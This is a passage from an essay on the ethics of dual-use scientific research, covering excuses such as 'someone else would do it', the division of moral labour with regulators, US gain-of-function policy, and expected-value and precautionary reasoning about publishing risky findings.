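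One of Hähnel's examples is the large language model, an AI system that produces text. Such a model could help terrorists find existing instructions for a bomb, but it could also help people develop new technologies with dangers of their own. No one can predict those technologies in detail, so the model's developers can't be negligent for failing to foresee a particular one. But if they know that such inventions are likely and release the model without any precautions, they may well be reckless.

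Intentions also matter to how much blame people deserve. A poisoner whose first attempt fails will try again, because he wants his victims to die. Vera will be relieved that the attempt failed. She may have been careless and may deserve a lot of blame, but it would be unfair to judge her as if she had wanted the victims to die.

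## When others would do the same work or are charged with judging it

Vera may accept that scientists have to think about misuse and still say that the decision isn't hers. Another group is working on the same method and will publish it by the summer, so she thinks keeping quiet would protect nobody. Governments also employ people to decide which research is too dangerous, and if they don't object to her work, she sees no reason to look for objections herself.

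### George's job offer

The best-known discussion of "if I don't do it, someone else will" is by Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. Williams imagines George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has had to take a job, and their small children are suffering because of it. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George objects to such research, but the older man replies that the laboratory won't close if he refuses, and that the post will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably push the work along faster.

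Williams thought that a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, would have to tell George to take the job and would find the answer obvious, because George's family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams doubted that this could be right. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. He thought that requiring George to drop his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans make that useful attacks his integrity.

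This is a good account of why George may refuse, but it is less useful to a researcher who has no objection to the work. The zealous young chemist can take the job without betraying any commitment, so any reason he has to refuse must come from what the research may do to people. Williams's story is also unusually favourable to the excuse that someone else would do the work, because George would slow the research down, whereas laboratories normally offer a post first to the person they expect to do it best.

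Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses the same excuse, and one of its examples is again a scientist who takes a job in chemical and biological warfare. Glover separates acts that make a very small difference from acts that make none. To show that small differences count, he imagines a hundred villagers who each have a hundred beans for lunch. A hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. Each bandit's theft now makes no noticeable difference to any villager, but together the thefts leave the villagers as hungry as before. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a larger one.

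The bean example doesn't apply to acts that make no difference at all, which would include George's if the other chemist were exactly as good as he is. Glover had more sympathy than Williams with judging acts by their outcomes, and he allowed that "someone else would do it anyway" is sometimes a valid excuse. But people who use it tend to forget side effects. A chemist who publicly turns down a weapons job may encourage others to do the same, while accepting the job makes it look more respectable.

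### What one scientist can delay

Thomas Douglas discusses the excuse as a defence of a narrower isolationism, the view that individual researchers and research groups may ignore the uses of their work but governments may not. He gives three replies.

Scientists can sometimes delay research by months or years, which may give governments time to write new rules or other scientists time to develop a defence. The H5N1 moratorium lasted a year because the scientists who had agreed to it kept to it.

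This is better evidence about groups than about individuals. Fouchier could have restarted his own experiments at any time, but if he had stopped alone, Kawaoka would presumably have continued. A single refusal matters most when very few laboratories can do the work. The resulting delay achieves little if nobody uses the extra time.

Douglas also points out that short delays can add up. Later discoveries depend on earlier ones, so delaying one result may delay many others, and if those are dangerous too, the effect on the risk of misuse could be large. But delays to good uses can add up in the same way. If Vera's method leads to better vaccines, a month's delay could hold up everything that depends on them. This reply therefore works best in a field where most later discoveries would also be dangerous.

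Douglas's last reply does not depend on whether a scientist's own work makes a difference. Many people think they should keep their carbon footprint down even if their own emissions hardly affect the climate, and a plausible reason is that they don't want to be part of a group that together does wrong. Similarly, a scientist who studies how to make H5N1 spread through the air may join a group that wrongly makes misuse possible, even if that scientist's own results add almost nothing to the danger. Douglas thinks scientists may have to consider the likely uses of their work to avoid joining such a group.

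### Robinson's island

A case from Barry and Øverland's book tests this last reply. Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and fifty other people each shovel a load of garden waste into the water until it rises and Robinson drowns. Fifty loads would have been enough, so Robinson would have died even if Tom had stayed at home. According to *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019), Barry and Øverland find it intuitive that Tom did something wrong, and that somebody could justifiably have used force to stop him and the others. It is harder to say why it was wrong to add a load that made no difference to whether Robinson drowned.

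Suppose forty loads of waste are enough to drown Robinson. If the fifty-one people tip theirs one after another, the first forty drown him and the last eleven contribute nothing. If they all tip at once, part of each load helps to raise the water, and had any one load been missing, Robinson would have died in a slightly different way. Tom may not know beforehand whether his load will help kill Robinson, but Barry and Øverland think the possibility that it will gives him a reason not to tip it. The reason is stronger when he is more likely to contribute and when the harm would be worse. It would be outweighed if Tom had to shovel waste into the lake to save his own life.

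Shelly Kagan's rival explanation depends on the chance of making a difference. Suppose a shop orders 25 more chickens from a factory farm for every 25 it sells. On a day when it sells 67, it orders 50, and it would still have ordered 50 if any one customer had stayed away. Kagan accepts that customers who somehow knew this would have no reason of this kind not to buy. Barry and Øverland can still give the first 50 customers a reason not to buy, because those customers' purchases were among the ones that led to the order.

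Suppose ten groups publish Vera's method in the same week, and a poisoner picks one of the ten papers and works from it. If that group had not published, he would have used another paper. On Kagan's view, groups that knew this had no reason to hold back. On Barry and Øverland's view, each group ran a one in ten risk of being the one whose paper he used. Their view seems closer to the truth, because if he used Vera's paper, she can hardly say that the poisoning has nothing to do with her.

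*Individual contributions to collective harm* objects that a reason of this kind is often too weak, because when millions of people contribute to a harm, one person's share may be minute. When Mary drives her SUV around the desert for fun, her emissions may make a drought hotter by a tiny fraction of a degree. If that is the only reason against the trip, a little enjoyment could outweigh it. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to explain what is wrong with Mary's driving, but it is much less serious for research, because few groups could discover a method like Vera's and a single paper may contain all the instructions an attacker needs.

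Another objection, which applies more directly to research, is that the view gives no reason to refrain to people who are certain they will not be among the contributors. For example, an eleventh group might post the method after the poisoner has already used it. *Individual contributions to collective harm* suggests that there is always some reason not to join in, just as there is always some reason not to vote for an evil politician. It is hard to see what reason the eleventh group would have, unless other poisoners might read the post.

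The article also expresses doubt that it is wrong to contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway. But the harm's inevitability didn't excuse Sassan, the assassin with a colleague ready to do the killing, so it can't be enough to clear Tom.

George is in a worse position than Tom. The other chemist will do the research only if George doesn't, so George can't hope that his contribution will turn out to be surplus. If he takes the job and his work goes into a weapon, he will have helped make it. A researcher who says "someone else would have done it" therefore admits doing it, whereas one who says "others were doing it too" may be able to add truthfully that the harm came from their work, not hers.

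Douglas uses this argument only to show that scientists should find out what they are joining. It doesn't show that George or Vera would be wrong to go ahead, because joining others means taking part in a wrong only if those others are doing wrong. Ten groups that publish a method because people urgently need vaccines may not be doing wrong.

### Leaving the judgment to regulators

Douglas thinks Vera's other excuse, which appeals to a division of moral labour, is more promising. On this view, different people and institutions have different moral responsibilities because that works better than giving everyone the same ones. John Rawls thought society's basic institutions should take care of distributive justice, so that individuals could pursue their own ends within the rules. Many people think about the professions similarly. A lawyer works for her client and leaves it to the legal system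 to reach a just verdict. A doctor does what is best for the patient in front of him and leaves it to others to share out the hospital's money.

Applied to science, the argument goes like this:

1. We want research to serve the public good, and we want to achieve this efficiently.
2. If expert bodies assess the likely uses of research, scientists needn't duplicate the work, people with training in security and ethics can do it, and one assessment can cover a whole class of projects.
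3. So the most efficient arrangement gives this job to expert bodies and leaves scientists to do science within the rules.
4. So individual scientists may ignore the likely uses of their work.

Douglas has two objections. The first is that the arrangement is an ideal that works only if both sides do their part. A lawyer may argue a weak case as well as she can because someone else argues the other side and a judge decides the case. If she knows the judge has taken a bribe, she can't defend herself by saying that justice was his responsibility. In 2014 Douglas doubted that scientific institutions were doing their part. Ethics committees examined how scientists carried out their experiments but were not generally asked to consider misuse of the results. Most funders considered a project's good uses but not its bad ones.

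The second objection is that even the ideal arrangement would probably leave scientists some responsibility for preventing misuse. A quick check for possible misuse, required only when the danger was clear and severe, would take very little time and might prevent a disaster, so it is difficult to believe that excusing scientists altogether would be more efficient. Other professions have similar exceptions. In many American states, a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens to kill someone may not simply continue the therapy and leave the rest to the police.

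So the argument can at best support permission to ignore misuse in most cases. That is a relief to most scientists, but it doesn't help anyone who faces Douglas's dual-use problem, which arises only when the risk is serious.

### Doubts about both judges

Some people take the opposite view, that scientists alone should deal with the risks because they are well placed to see how people could misuse their work. In *Addressing the risks of dual use research* (*Research Ethics*), Lev and Keren (2025) call this the maximalist claim and examine two ways scientists might meet that responsibility.

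They could follow a precautionary principle, but Lev and Keren think this gives little guidance. Under David Resnik's version, for example, which is quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, people should take reasonable measures against plausible and serious harms. Vera could agree with this and still not know whether to publish.

Lev and Keren argue that scientists who weigh the risks against the benefits themselves are prone to get this wrong, because of biases and limited knowledge. They would rather divide the responsibility between scientists and others who are more likely to reach unbiased and comprehensive conclusions.

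*Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) gives more specific reasons for the same doubt. The risks often concern national security, which is outside most biologists' expertise, and some of the evidence may be classified. Scientists also need publications for their careers, and publishers make money from them. In 2005 *Science* accepted a paper about reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which killed at least 50 million people. The American advisory board unanimously supported publication, but the editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

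Kennedy may have been right about that paper, but it is still worrying if an editor decides before the people with access to security advice have reported.

Regulators can go wrong too. Evans and colleagues think some censorship of research is justified, but they point out that governments which persecute their opponents routinely claim the opponents' speech is dangerous. If officials can suppress a paper whenever they calculate that its harms exceed its benefits, and nobody oversees them, they have an excuse to suppress almost anything. Evans and colleagues therefore want to borrow safeguards from the theory of free speech. A scientist may have good reason to distrust a particular regulator, but that doesn't remove the scientist's own bias.

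*Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026), also in *Research Ethics*, examines whether current safeguards are enough. It reports that scholars agree everyone with a stake in such research has ethical responsibilities, beginning with researchers. If so, the maximalists are wrong to leave the risks entirely to scientists. How much Vera may leave to others still depends on what they are doing.

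### American rules at the end of 2026

In May 2025 a presidential executive order led American agencies to suspend funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, and called for a new policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, told scientists in its *Implementation Update* that accountability was "shared across all partners", and encouraged all of them to assess their own research. A June notice, summarised by the University of Maine, ended support for such projects in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest at least until the new policy took effect.

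The policy didn't appear until July 2026, so for more than a year scientists were supposed to assess their projects while the government was still writing the rules. This is the situation in Douglas's first objection, and it would have been strange for a scientist to respond by assessing nothing.

Under the policy that the United States Government finally issued, the work is divided as follows:

1. The lead researcher decides whether a proposal is, or could turn out to be, dangerous gain-of-function research.
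2. If it could, the researcher and a committee at the same institution make an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five expert members with no conflict of interest.
3. If an agency is considering the project for funding, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment, with a plan for making sure that the prohibited kind of research does not take place.
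4. A single independent board reviews the assessment and makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the project.

This is much closer to a division of moral labour than what Douglas described in 2014, but it doesn't let scientists stop thinking about how their work could do harm. The later steps depend heavily on the first. Funding agencies are supposed to check the researchers' answers, but the independent board may audit no more than a quarter of the negative ones each year. The bias that worries Lev and Keren can therefore enter at the first step, when someone who wants a grant decides whether the project needs closer review.

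The policy could also miss a case like the mousepox experiment. It covers research that "could potentially" have one of the listed results, meaning that experts think the result has a non-trivial likelihood. It excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. If the mousepox scientists thought a lethal virus was unlikely enough, an honest researcher in their position today might answer "no", in which case the project would never reach the independent board and the duty to halt and report would begin only when the mice died.

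The arrangement is also unfinished. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the board and until 17 November to issue guidance, but institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their committees. An American university could therefore lack the committee that the second step requires in early December without breaking any rule. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the projects flagged in 2025 on hold until the guidance and the board were in place.

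*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports 40 suspended projects. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. Even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control, thought the policy might prove either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage all research into infectious disease.

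If a tuberculosis project is harmless, suspending it is a loss, and its leader may reasonably doubt the regulators' judgment. But regulators whose definition includes harmless projects may also have missed some dangerous ones, so a scientist who knows of a serious danger can't treat their silence as proof that the work is safe.

### What the rules leave to scientists

The American policy has large gaps even as written. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents on a computer, unless a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern is involved. A university with federal grants must report dangerous gain-of-function work that someone else pays for, but the policy only encourages the university to stop it. The policy also encourages, but doesn't require, companies and institutes without federal money to have similar oversight.

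The policy covers publication in even less detail. It requires authors to describe their precautions in the cover letter if a journal asks, and it suggests that editors consider a stricter review of some papers. Evans and colleagues quote a 2016 report in which the American advisory board said that the government had no authority to order changes to a publication it doesn't own or control. The government can attach conditions to its grants, but for much research, authors and editors make the final decision to publish.

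Other rules may reduce the danger without requiring anyone to judge a paper. By 13 July 2027, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers who follow a national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory news. If screening stops dangerous customers, some published methods will become harder to misuse. A draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend laboratory safety guidelines written for genetic engineering to all biological hazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. This would help prevent accidents, but Vera couldn't use it to judge whether a reader might poison people.

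The European Union relies partly on export control. A 2021 regulation requires a licence to send listed pathogens, or the technology for producing them, out of the Union, but exempts basic scientific research and information already public. Under an earlier version of the regulation, the Dutch government made Fouchier apply for a licence before he sent his H5N1 paper to *Science*, so officials judged that publication in advance. But the exemption means that a scientist has to decide whether her work counts as basic research before any official sees it. Horizon Europe, the Union's research programme, also leaves the first judgement to scientists, by asking applicants whether anyone could misuse their results.

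The World Health Organization's global framework for the responsible use of the life sciences gives countries non-binding guidance. In it, the WHO asks governments, funders, research institutes and others to help manage the risks. *Oversight of Dual-Use Research* suggests that national ethics committees could give ethical advice, which would fill one of the gaps Douglas noticed. But international guidance doesn't excuse scientists when an institution is missing. According to *Unmet Expectations*, life scientists should follow the rules when nobody is supervising them and act on their own initiative where there are no rules yet.

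Editors are the last people who could stop Vera's paper. The WHO met major publishers in September 2025 to discuss how journals identify and handle risky research, and its *Governance of dual-use research* lists declarations by authors among the existing methods. The new American board would have no reason to look at Vera's method, because it doesn't make any biological agent more dangerous. If a journal asks her to declare whether anyone could misuse her work, the editor will probably start from her answer, and she can't answer by saying that somebody else is responsible for knowing.

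## Weighing expected benefits against expected harms

If Vera has to judge her own work, she needs a way to compare the people her method may save with the people it may kill. The usual way is to estimate how good or bad each possible outcome would be, multiply that by its probability, and add up the results to get the expected value of going ahead. A consequentialist will normally tell her to choose the option with the highest expected value, whether she would be doing harm, enabling it or allowing it. If large benefits could ever make it reasonable to disregard risks, one might expect them to do so on this view.

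People who say that benefits do not cancel harms may mean, among other things, that researchers must still count the risks or that benefits do not justify an avoidable risk. Arithmetic is enough to test these two claims.

### An example with numbers

In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid, Thomas Douglas imagines a scientist deciding whether to study how a flu virus might come to spread between people through the air. If she does the research, there is a 50 per cent chance that it leads to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and, independently, a 5 per cent chance that it leads to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. If she doesn't, nobody else will, and neither outcome will happen.

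| Outcome | Value in lives | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vaccine, no attack | 5,000 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | −100,000 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | −2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | −95,000 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0 |
| Total | | | −2,500 |

(For the last outcome the chapter prints 0.5 × 0.05, which must be a slip, since the answer it gives is 0.475.) A quicker way to get the same total is to subtract the expected deaths from the expected lives saved. The vaccine saves an expected 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,500 lives and the attack kills an expected 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000 people, a net loss of 2,500 lives. Staying at home has a value of zero, which is better, so the scientist should stay at home.

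The vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack, but the attack would kill twenty times as many people as the vaccine would save. If the scientist left the attack out of her calculation because the research has benefits, she would expect to save 2,500 lives and go ahead with a project that, on average, kills 2,500 more people than it saves. So even someone who cares only about outcomes can't ignore the risks.

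Some consequentialists think the right act is the one that turns out best, whatever anyone could have expected. On their view, the scientist acts rightly if she goes ahead and the only result is a vaccine. But she can't know the result when she decides, so she still needs to consider the risk of an attack.

Douglas suggests that scientists might save time by following a simple rule: proceed as if there were no risk of misuse unless there is a clear and present one. But before recommending this rule, somebody has to compare its likely results with those of other rules, which requires taking the risks of misuse into account. The rule also doesn't cover the cases that people argue about, where the risk is clear and present.

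### Discounting the deaths that others cause

Suppose the deaths in the attack count for less because a terrorist carries it out. Let *w* be the weight of a death the scientist enables, relative to a death she prevents. The total is then 2,500 − 5,000*w*, which is zero when *w* is 0.5. She should go ahead only if a death she enables counts for less than half as much as a death she prevents.

Believing that enabling harm is less serious than doing it does not justify such a low weight, because the scientist has to compare enabling deaths with allowing them. If she doesn't do the research, she allows the deaths that the vaccine would have prevented. Someone who thinks that supplying the means for harm is morally equivalent to allowing it should set *w* at 1, and someone who thinks it is worse than allowing should set it higher. To set *w* below 0.5, one would have to believe that enabling a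 death is less than half as serious as failing to prevent one. Only the weak excuse that the terrorist's free choice relieves the scientist of responsibility could support that belief.

Douglas lists other reasons that might justify a discount, for example that the scientist foresees the attack but doesn't intend it. He leaves open whether they are good reasons, but suggests that anyone who believes in the discount include it in the calculation. This is useful because people then have to say how much they think intentions matter. For this project to look worthwhile, intentions would have to matter so much that 100,000 deaths count as something like 40,000, which is harder to assert than that intentions matter.

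The scientist may also say that others are about to make the same discovery. Suppose that if she abstains, someone else will produce the same knowledge with probability *q*, and with the same consequences. Abstaining then has an expected value of −2,500*q* instead of zero, so her decision to go ahead changes the expected value by −2,500(1 − *q*). If *q* is 0.9, the expected net loss from going ahead is 250 lives rather than 2,500, and if *q* is 1, it is zero. Because the change is never positive, competition can weaken the case against a harmful project without giving her a reason to pursue it. Competition also weakens the case for good projects, because a scientist whose rivals would have found the vaccine anyway can claim only a small part of the benefit.

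The exception is when a rival would do the work more dangerously. Suppose a careless group is 90 per cent likely to make the discovery if the scientist abstains, and that the way it publishes would raise the chance of an attack to 8 per cent. The group's project has an expected value of 2,500 − 8,000 = −5,500, so abstaining has an expected value of −4,950, which is worse than the −2,500 for going ahead. George's older colleague made a similar argument for taking the weapons job. The argument works only if the scientist's going ahead keeps the careless group from publishing, because otherwise there will be two dangerous papers instead of one.

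### When there is a safer project

If the scientist finds a way to lower the chance of an attack from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, the project's net expected value is 2,500 − 2,000 = +500, and she can truthfully say that its benefits outweigh its risks.

The scientist could also look for the vaccine in another way. This second project has only a 40 per cent chance of success, but it would reveal much less to a terrorist, so the chance of an attack is 0.1 per cent. On balance, it would save an expected 2,000 − 100 = 1,900 lives. The riskier project would, on average, save 500 more lives than this one but cause 1,900 more deaths. The scientist would be wrong to choose the riskier project just because its balance is positive, since that shows only that it is better than doing nothing, and there are usually other alternatives.

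She might want to do both. If the two projects succeed or fail independently, and a second vaccine would save nobody whom the first one hadn't saved, starting them together raises the chance of getting a vaccine to 70 per cent. But the expected value is 3,500 − 2,100 = 1,400, which is less than she would get from the safer project alone. She would do better to start with the safer project and begin the riskier one only if the safer one fails, since the riskier one would then be worth 500 again. This plan has an expected value of 2,200, but the delay could matter a great deal if a pandemic were about to start.

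American funders adopted a similar principle in 2013. Shinomiya and colleagues list the seven criteria that a proposal for making H5N1 more transmissible had to meet, one of which was that no feasible alternative would answer the same scientific question with less risk. This requirement is sensible, but whether a proposal meets it depends on how the applicant describes the question. Only an experiment with H5N1 can show for certain whether H5N1 can spread between ferrets, while there are many other ways to work on reducing deaths in the next pandemic. An applicant can always meet the criterion by describing the question narrowly enough, so it is better to compare projects by the good they are supposed to do.

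Scientists don't always learn as much from safer methods. Shinomiya and colleagues mention a study that used a stand-in virus to examine how more than a hundred mutations would affect the virus that causes COVID-19. Some of the mutations the researchers singled out later played a part in real epidemics, but other important ones did not stand out in the same way. With a method like this, the reduction in danger has to outweigh the information lost. In the invented example it easily does, but in a real case somebody would have to check.

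### Credit for vaccines and blame for attacks

If Vera is not to blame for a poisoning because the poisoner freely chose to misuse her research, she also seems to deserve no credit for vaccines that other people freely chose to make with it. To claim the credit but reject the blame, she has to explain how the two cases differ.

Evans describes vaccination as a collective action. Scientists publish their results, companies use them to develop vaccines, regulators check the vaccines' safety, nurses give the injections, and epidemiologists watch for side effects. These people may have quite different motives, but they respond to one another and work towards the same end. Terrorists who use published research are more likely to be "parasitic" on it, using scientists' work for something the scientists would hate. Vera could therefore reply that she is a partner of the people who make the vaccines,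 but not of the poisoner.

An architect shares the credit for a school that builders put up from her drawings, but she is not an accomplice of a burglar who studies the same drawings. She still bears some responsibility for the burglary if the drawings show where to cut the alarm cable and she published them knowing that burglars would look at them. Uniacke's conditions for responsibility concern whether a person foresaw the harm and supplied the means, and they don't require a shared aim.

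The difference between partners and parasites doesn't affect the expected value either. The vaccine saves 5,000 people if many others do their jobs, and the attack kills 100,000 if a terrorist succeeds. The calculation weights each outcome by its probability. If the scientist wants to discount whatever depends on other people's choices, she has to discount the vaccine too. With the same weight *w* on both sides, the total is 2,500*w* − 5,000*w*, which is negative for any positive *w*.

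Evans's account also gives a reason to be careful with optimistic estimates. If a vaccine saves lives only when several institutions all succeed, its chance of saving them is lower than the chance of success at any one stage. If there are five stages, and each has an 87 per cent chance of going well when the earlier ones do, the chance that all five go well is about 50 per cent, the figure in the example. If one stage, such as distribution, has only a 40 per cent chance, the overall figure falls to 23 per cent. The project with a 2 per cent risk of an attack is then worth about −850 instead of +500, even though the science is the same.

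Misuse can also depend on institutions. Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, involved many laboratories, factories and officials. But a hostile individual may be able to act alone, whereas a vaccination campaign always needs many people.

A possible objection is that this lets a government suppress good research merely because its own health service is too weak to use the results. Evans replies that governments need not always regulate the research, and that improving hospitals or disease monitoring may be the better response if it would make the benefits more likely. This is right as a recommendation to governments, but a scientist who has to decide this year has to judge the likely benefits by the health services that exist now.

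### Knowledge as a value in itself

So far the calculations have included only lives. Some scientists would say this leaves out the main point of research, because knowledge is worth having even if nobody ever uses it.

As Douglas argued against isolationism, knowledge can be valuable in itself without outweighing everything else. An assessment of expected benefits and harms should therefore count the value of knowledge alongside the lives at stake.

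Let *K* be the value of the knowledge itself, measured in lives, apart from anything people might do with it. In the original example the total becomes *K* − 2,500, so the scientist should go ahead only if finding out how the virus might spread is worth more than 2,500 lives. Hardly anyone would value a fact about influenza that highly. *K* could decide the matter if the other expected benefits and harms nearly cancelled out. It matters less in choosing between a risky project and a safer one, because the safer one will usually produce some knowledge too.

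Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023) offer a more careful defence in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*. They argue that giving an organism a new property is one of the best ways to find out what causes what in biology, and that such experiments helped to establish that genes are made of DNA. The great majority of these experiments endanger nobody. Casadevall and colleagues also warn that for some important questions, ignorance may be riskier than the experiment. But they say that the value of the knowledge should be weighed alongside the practical benefits and the risks, and that scientists shouldn't do an experiment just because they can. Their argument supports including *K* in the sum, but not leaving out the other terms.

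Evans agrees that science is valuable for its own sake, but thinks much of this value also depends on institutions, since people need schools and good journalism to share in what scientists discover. If so, even *K* may be smaller than a scientist in the field would think.

### Risk aversion

Expected value treats a safe option and a gamble as equally good if their average outcomes are the same. Douglas gives the example of a finding with a 50 per cent chance of a use worth 100 and a 50 per cent chance of a misuse worth −100. Publishing it has an expected value of zero, and so does keeping it secret. But if the scientist publishes, there is a 25 per cent chance that only the misuse will happen, leaving the world worse off by 100. Many people would keep the finding secret for that reason, and some philosophers think they would be right.

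The case for caution is stronger when the stakes are high. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, Selgelid imagines a bet on one roll of a die. You lose $100,000 if it lands on six, and win $20,001 if it lands on anything else. On average you gain 83 cents. Most people would still refuse, because they would have a one in six chance of losing their home. They might accept a similar bet for a few dollars, especially if they could play it all day and let the wins and losses even out, which nobody can do with pandemics.

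Selgelid then applies the idea to a hypothetical choice about whether to do H5N1 research. Without the research, there is a 10 per cent chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people. The research would not change the chance of a natural pandemic, but if one occurred, there would be a 50 per cent chance that new control measures would limit the deaths to 40 million. The research would also add a 1 per cent chance that an accident or an attack releases a virus like the natural one, and a 0.1 per cent chance that an accident or an attack releases a worse virus that kills between 1 and 2.5 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 10 million without the research and 9.66 million with it.

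On average, the research prevents 3 million deaths and causes 2.66 million, so expected value favours it by 340,000 lives. But anyone who thinks a death caused by the research is even 13 per cent worse than a death it fails to prevent will reach the opposite conclusion.

The "maximin" rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, also gives the opposite conclusion. The worst outcome is 2.5 billion deaths with the research and 100 million without it, so maximin forbids the research. As Selgelid points out, the rule takes no account of how likely the worst outcomes are or how much good one gives up to avoid them. It would still forbid the research if the chance of the worst pandemic were one in a trillion and the research were almost certain to prevent the natural one.

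Ordinary caution is harder to apply than maximin, because the choice depends on which disaster one wants to avoid. The research lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills at least 100 million people from 10 per cent to 5.7 per cent, but raises the chance of one that kills at least a billion from zero to 0.1 per cent. A cautious person could support or oppose the research, depending on whether they think a billion deaths would be much more than ten times as bad as 100 million, perhaps because civilisation might not recover.

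Under the "maximax" decision rule, people choose the option with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is and whatever else might happen. Because it disregards the risks, it is the closest thing in decision theory to the benefit defense. Selgelid thinks it may be reasonable when there is little to lose, as when someone spends a dollar on a lottery ticket. But anyone who always followed it would sell their house to buy a ticket if the prize were large enough. Dual-use problems arise only when there is a great deal to lose, so maximax is especially unsuitable for them.

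### Precaution

People who distrust such calculations often appeal to a precautionary principle instead. A weak version in the Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Applied to research, this would mean that Vera can't ignore possible misuse just because nobody has proved it will happen. An expected-value calculation implies the same, because it counts a possible harm even when the probability is well below 1.

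Under the strongest version of the precautionary principle, one must never do anything that might have a seriously dangerous result. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this is incoherent. The principle would forbid the H5N1 research because it might cause a pandemic, but it would also forbid abandoning the research because that might leave people defenceless against a natural pandemic.

Sunstein prefers a version of the precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes that are likely enough. Clarke objects that this can lead to the same kind of conflict. On Selgelid's numbers, a rule against any option with at least a 1 per cent chance of 100 million deaths forbids both doing the research and not doing it, while a rule against any option with at least a 0.05 per cent chance of a billion deaths forbids only the research. The result therefore depends largely on the thresholds,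 and it is hard to see how anyone could choose them without comparing how bad and how likely the various disasters would be. Precaution can be a good reason to give the worst outcomes extra weight, but it doesn't remove the need for that comparison.

### When nobody knows the numbers

A more practical objection is that researchers don't have probabilities like these. The record of laboratory accidents gives some idea of how often viruses escape, but there is no similar record for estimating how likely a terrorist is to use a particular paper. There is also no agreed scale for everything that matters. Douglas suggests that health economists' quality-adjusted life years would be a better measure than deaths because they include illness. But they would still leave out harms such as the loss of privacy if a government responded to an attack with mass surveillance.

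He concludes that people should calculate expected values as well as they can and treat the results as an imperfect guide. A scientist might reasonably choose a project with a slightly lower expected value because its risks are much better understood.

Even a rough calculation can show how likely an attack would have to be for the expected harm to equal the expected benefit. Suppose Vera expects her method to save 2,500 people on average, and thinks an attack would kill 100,000. Expected deaths equal expected lives saved if the chance of an attack is 2.5 per cent, so she only needs to judge whether the chance is higher or lower than that. If a security expert tells her it is far lower, she has a fairly good answer. If the expert can't say, the case for publishing is shaky, and a precaution that clearly brought the risk below 2.5 per cent would be worth some effort.

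A scientist's own estimates of benefits and harms may be biased. Evans mentions that people tend to give too much weight to goods close to them, such as a scientist's enjoyment of the work, and too little to effects on strangers in the future. Douglas argues that an expert's overall impression may be even more biased, and that writing down the numbers makes the bias easier to notice. People who regularly underestimate the probability of disasters can also correct for this by giving disasters more weight.

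Putting numbers on only one side can distort a comparison of risks and benefits. When the US government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits of making viruses more dangerous, the consultants at Gryphon Scientific put figures on many of the risks. But their managing director said in 2015 that they would assess the benefits only in words, because there weren't enough data. Without a figure for a benefit such as a vaccine, readers may overlook it or imagine it to be as large as they like.

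### What the H5N1 experiments achieved

The dispute about the 2011 ferret experiments is therefore largely about their expected benefits. Defenders of the experiments claim that the results would help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature, help companies prepare vaccines, and alert governments to the threat.

Casadevall and colleagues emphasise that before the experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 had the potential to spread between mammals through the air. Nobody could have predicted this from the virus's genes, and there had been no past epidemics to learn from. They argue that the experiments settled the question and made it more urgent to prepare.

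Critics accept that the experiments produced knowledge but doubt that it will save many lives. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, they make several points:

- A natural pandemic virus may turn out to be different from the ones made in the laboratory, and the same mutation can have different effects in different strains.
- International monitoring is too weak to find a dangerous virus in time, and the swine flu pandemic of 2009 suggested that even early detection doesn't do much to contain one.
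- Companies are unlikely to develop and stockpile a vaccine against a pandemic strain before it exists.

Evans adds that public awareness of pandemics needs a long and wide conversation, and is unlikely to depend on two papers. Most of these objections concern institutions, so better monitoring or a different vaccine industry could make some of them outdated. For now, they are reasons to assign the benefits a lower probability.

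Shinomiya and colleagues report that during the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists designed the genetic sequence for a vaccine within days of learning the virus's genome, then spent most of the following year testing it. Having a laboratory-made version of the virus in advance would not have shortened those tests by much. Shinomiya and colleagues found no evidence that experiments of this kind on coronaviruses had helped anyone predict the epidemic strain or choose a vaccine, and concluded that the risks had become clearer while the benefits looked smaller. Their conclusion is reasonable for vaccines in general but is weaker evidence about H5N1, since the experiments they discuss concerned a different family of viruses and had been going on for only a few years, as they acknowledge.

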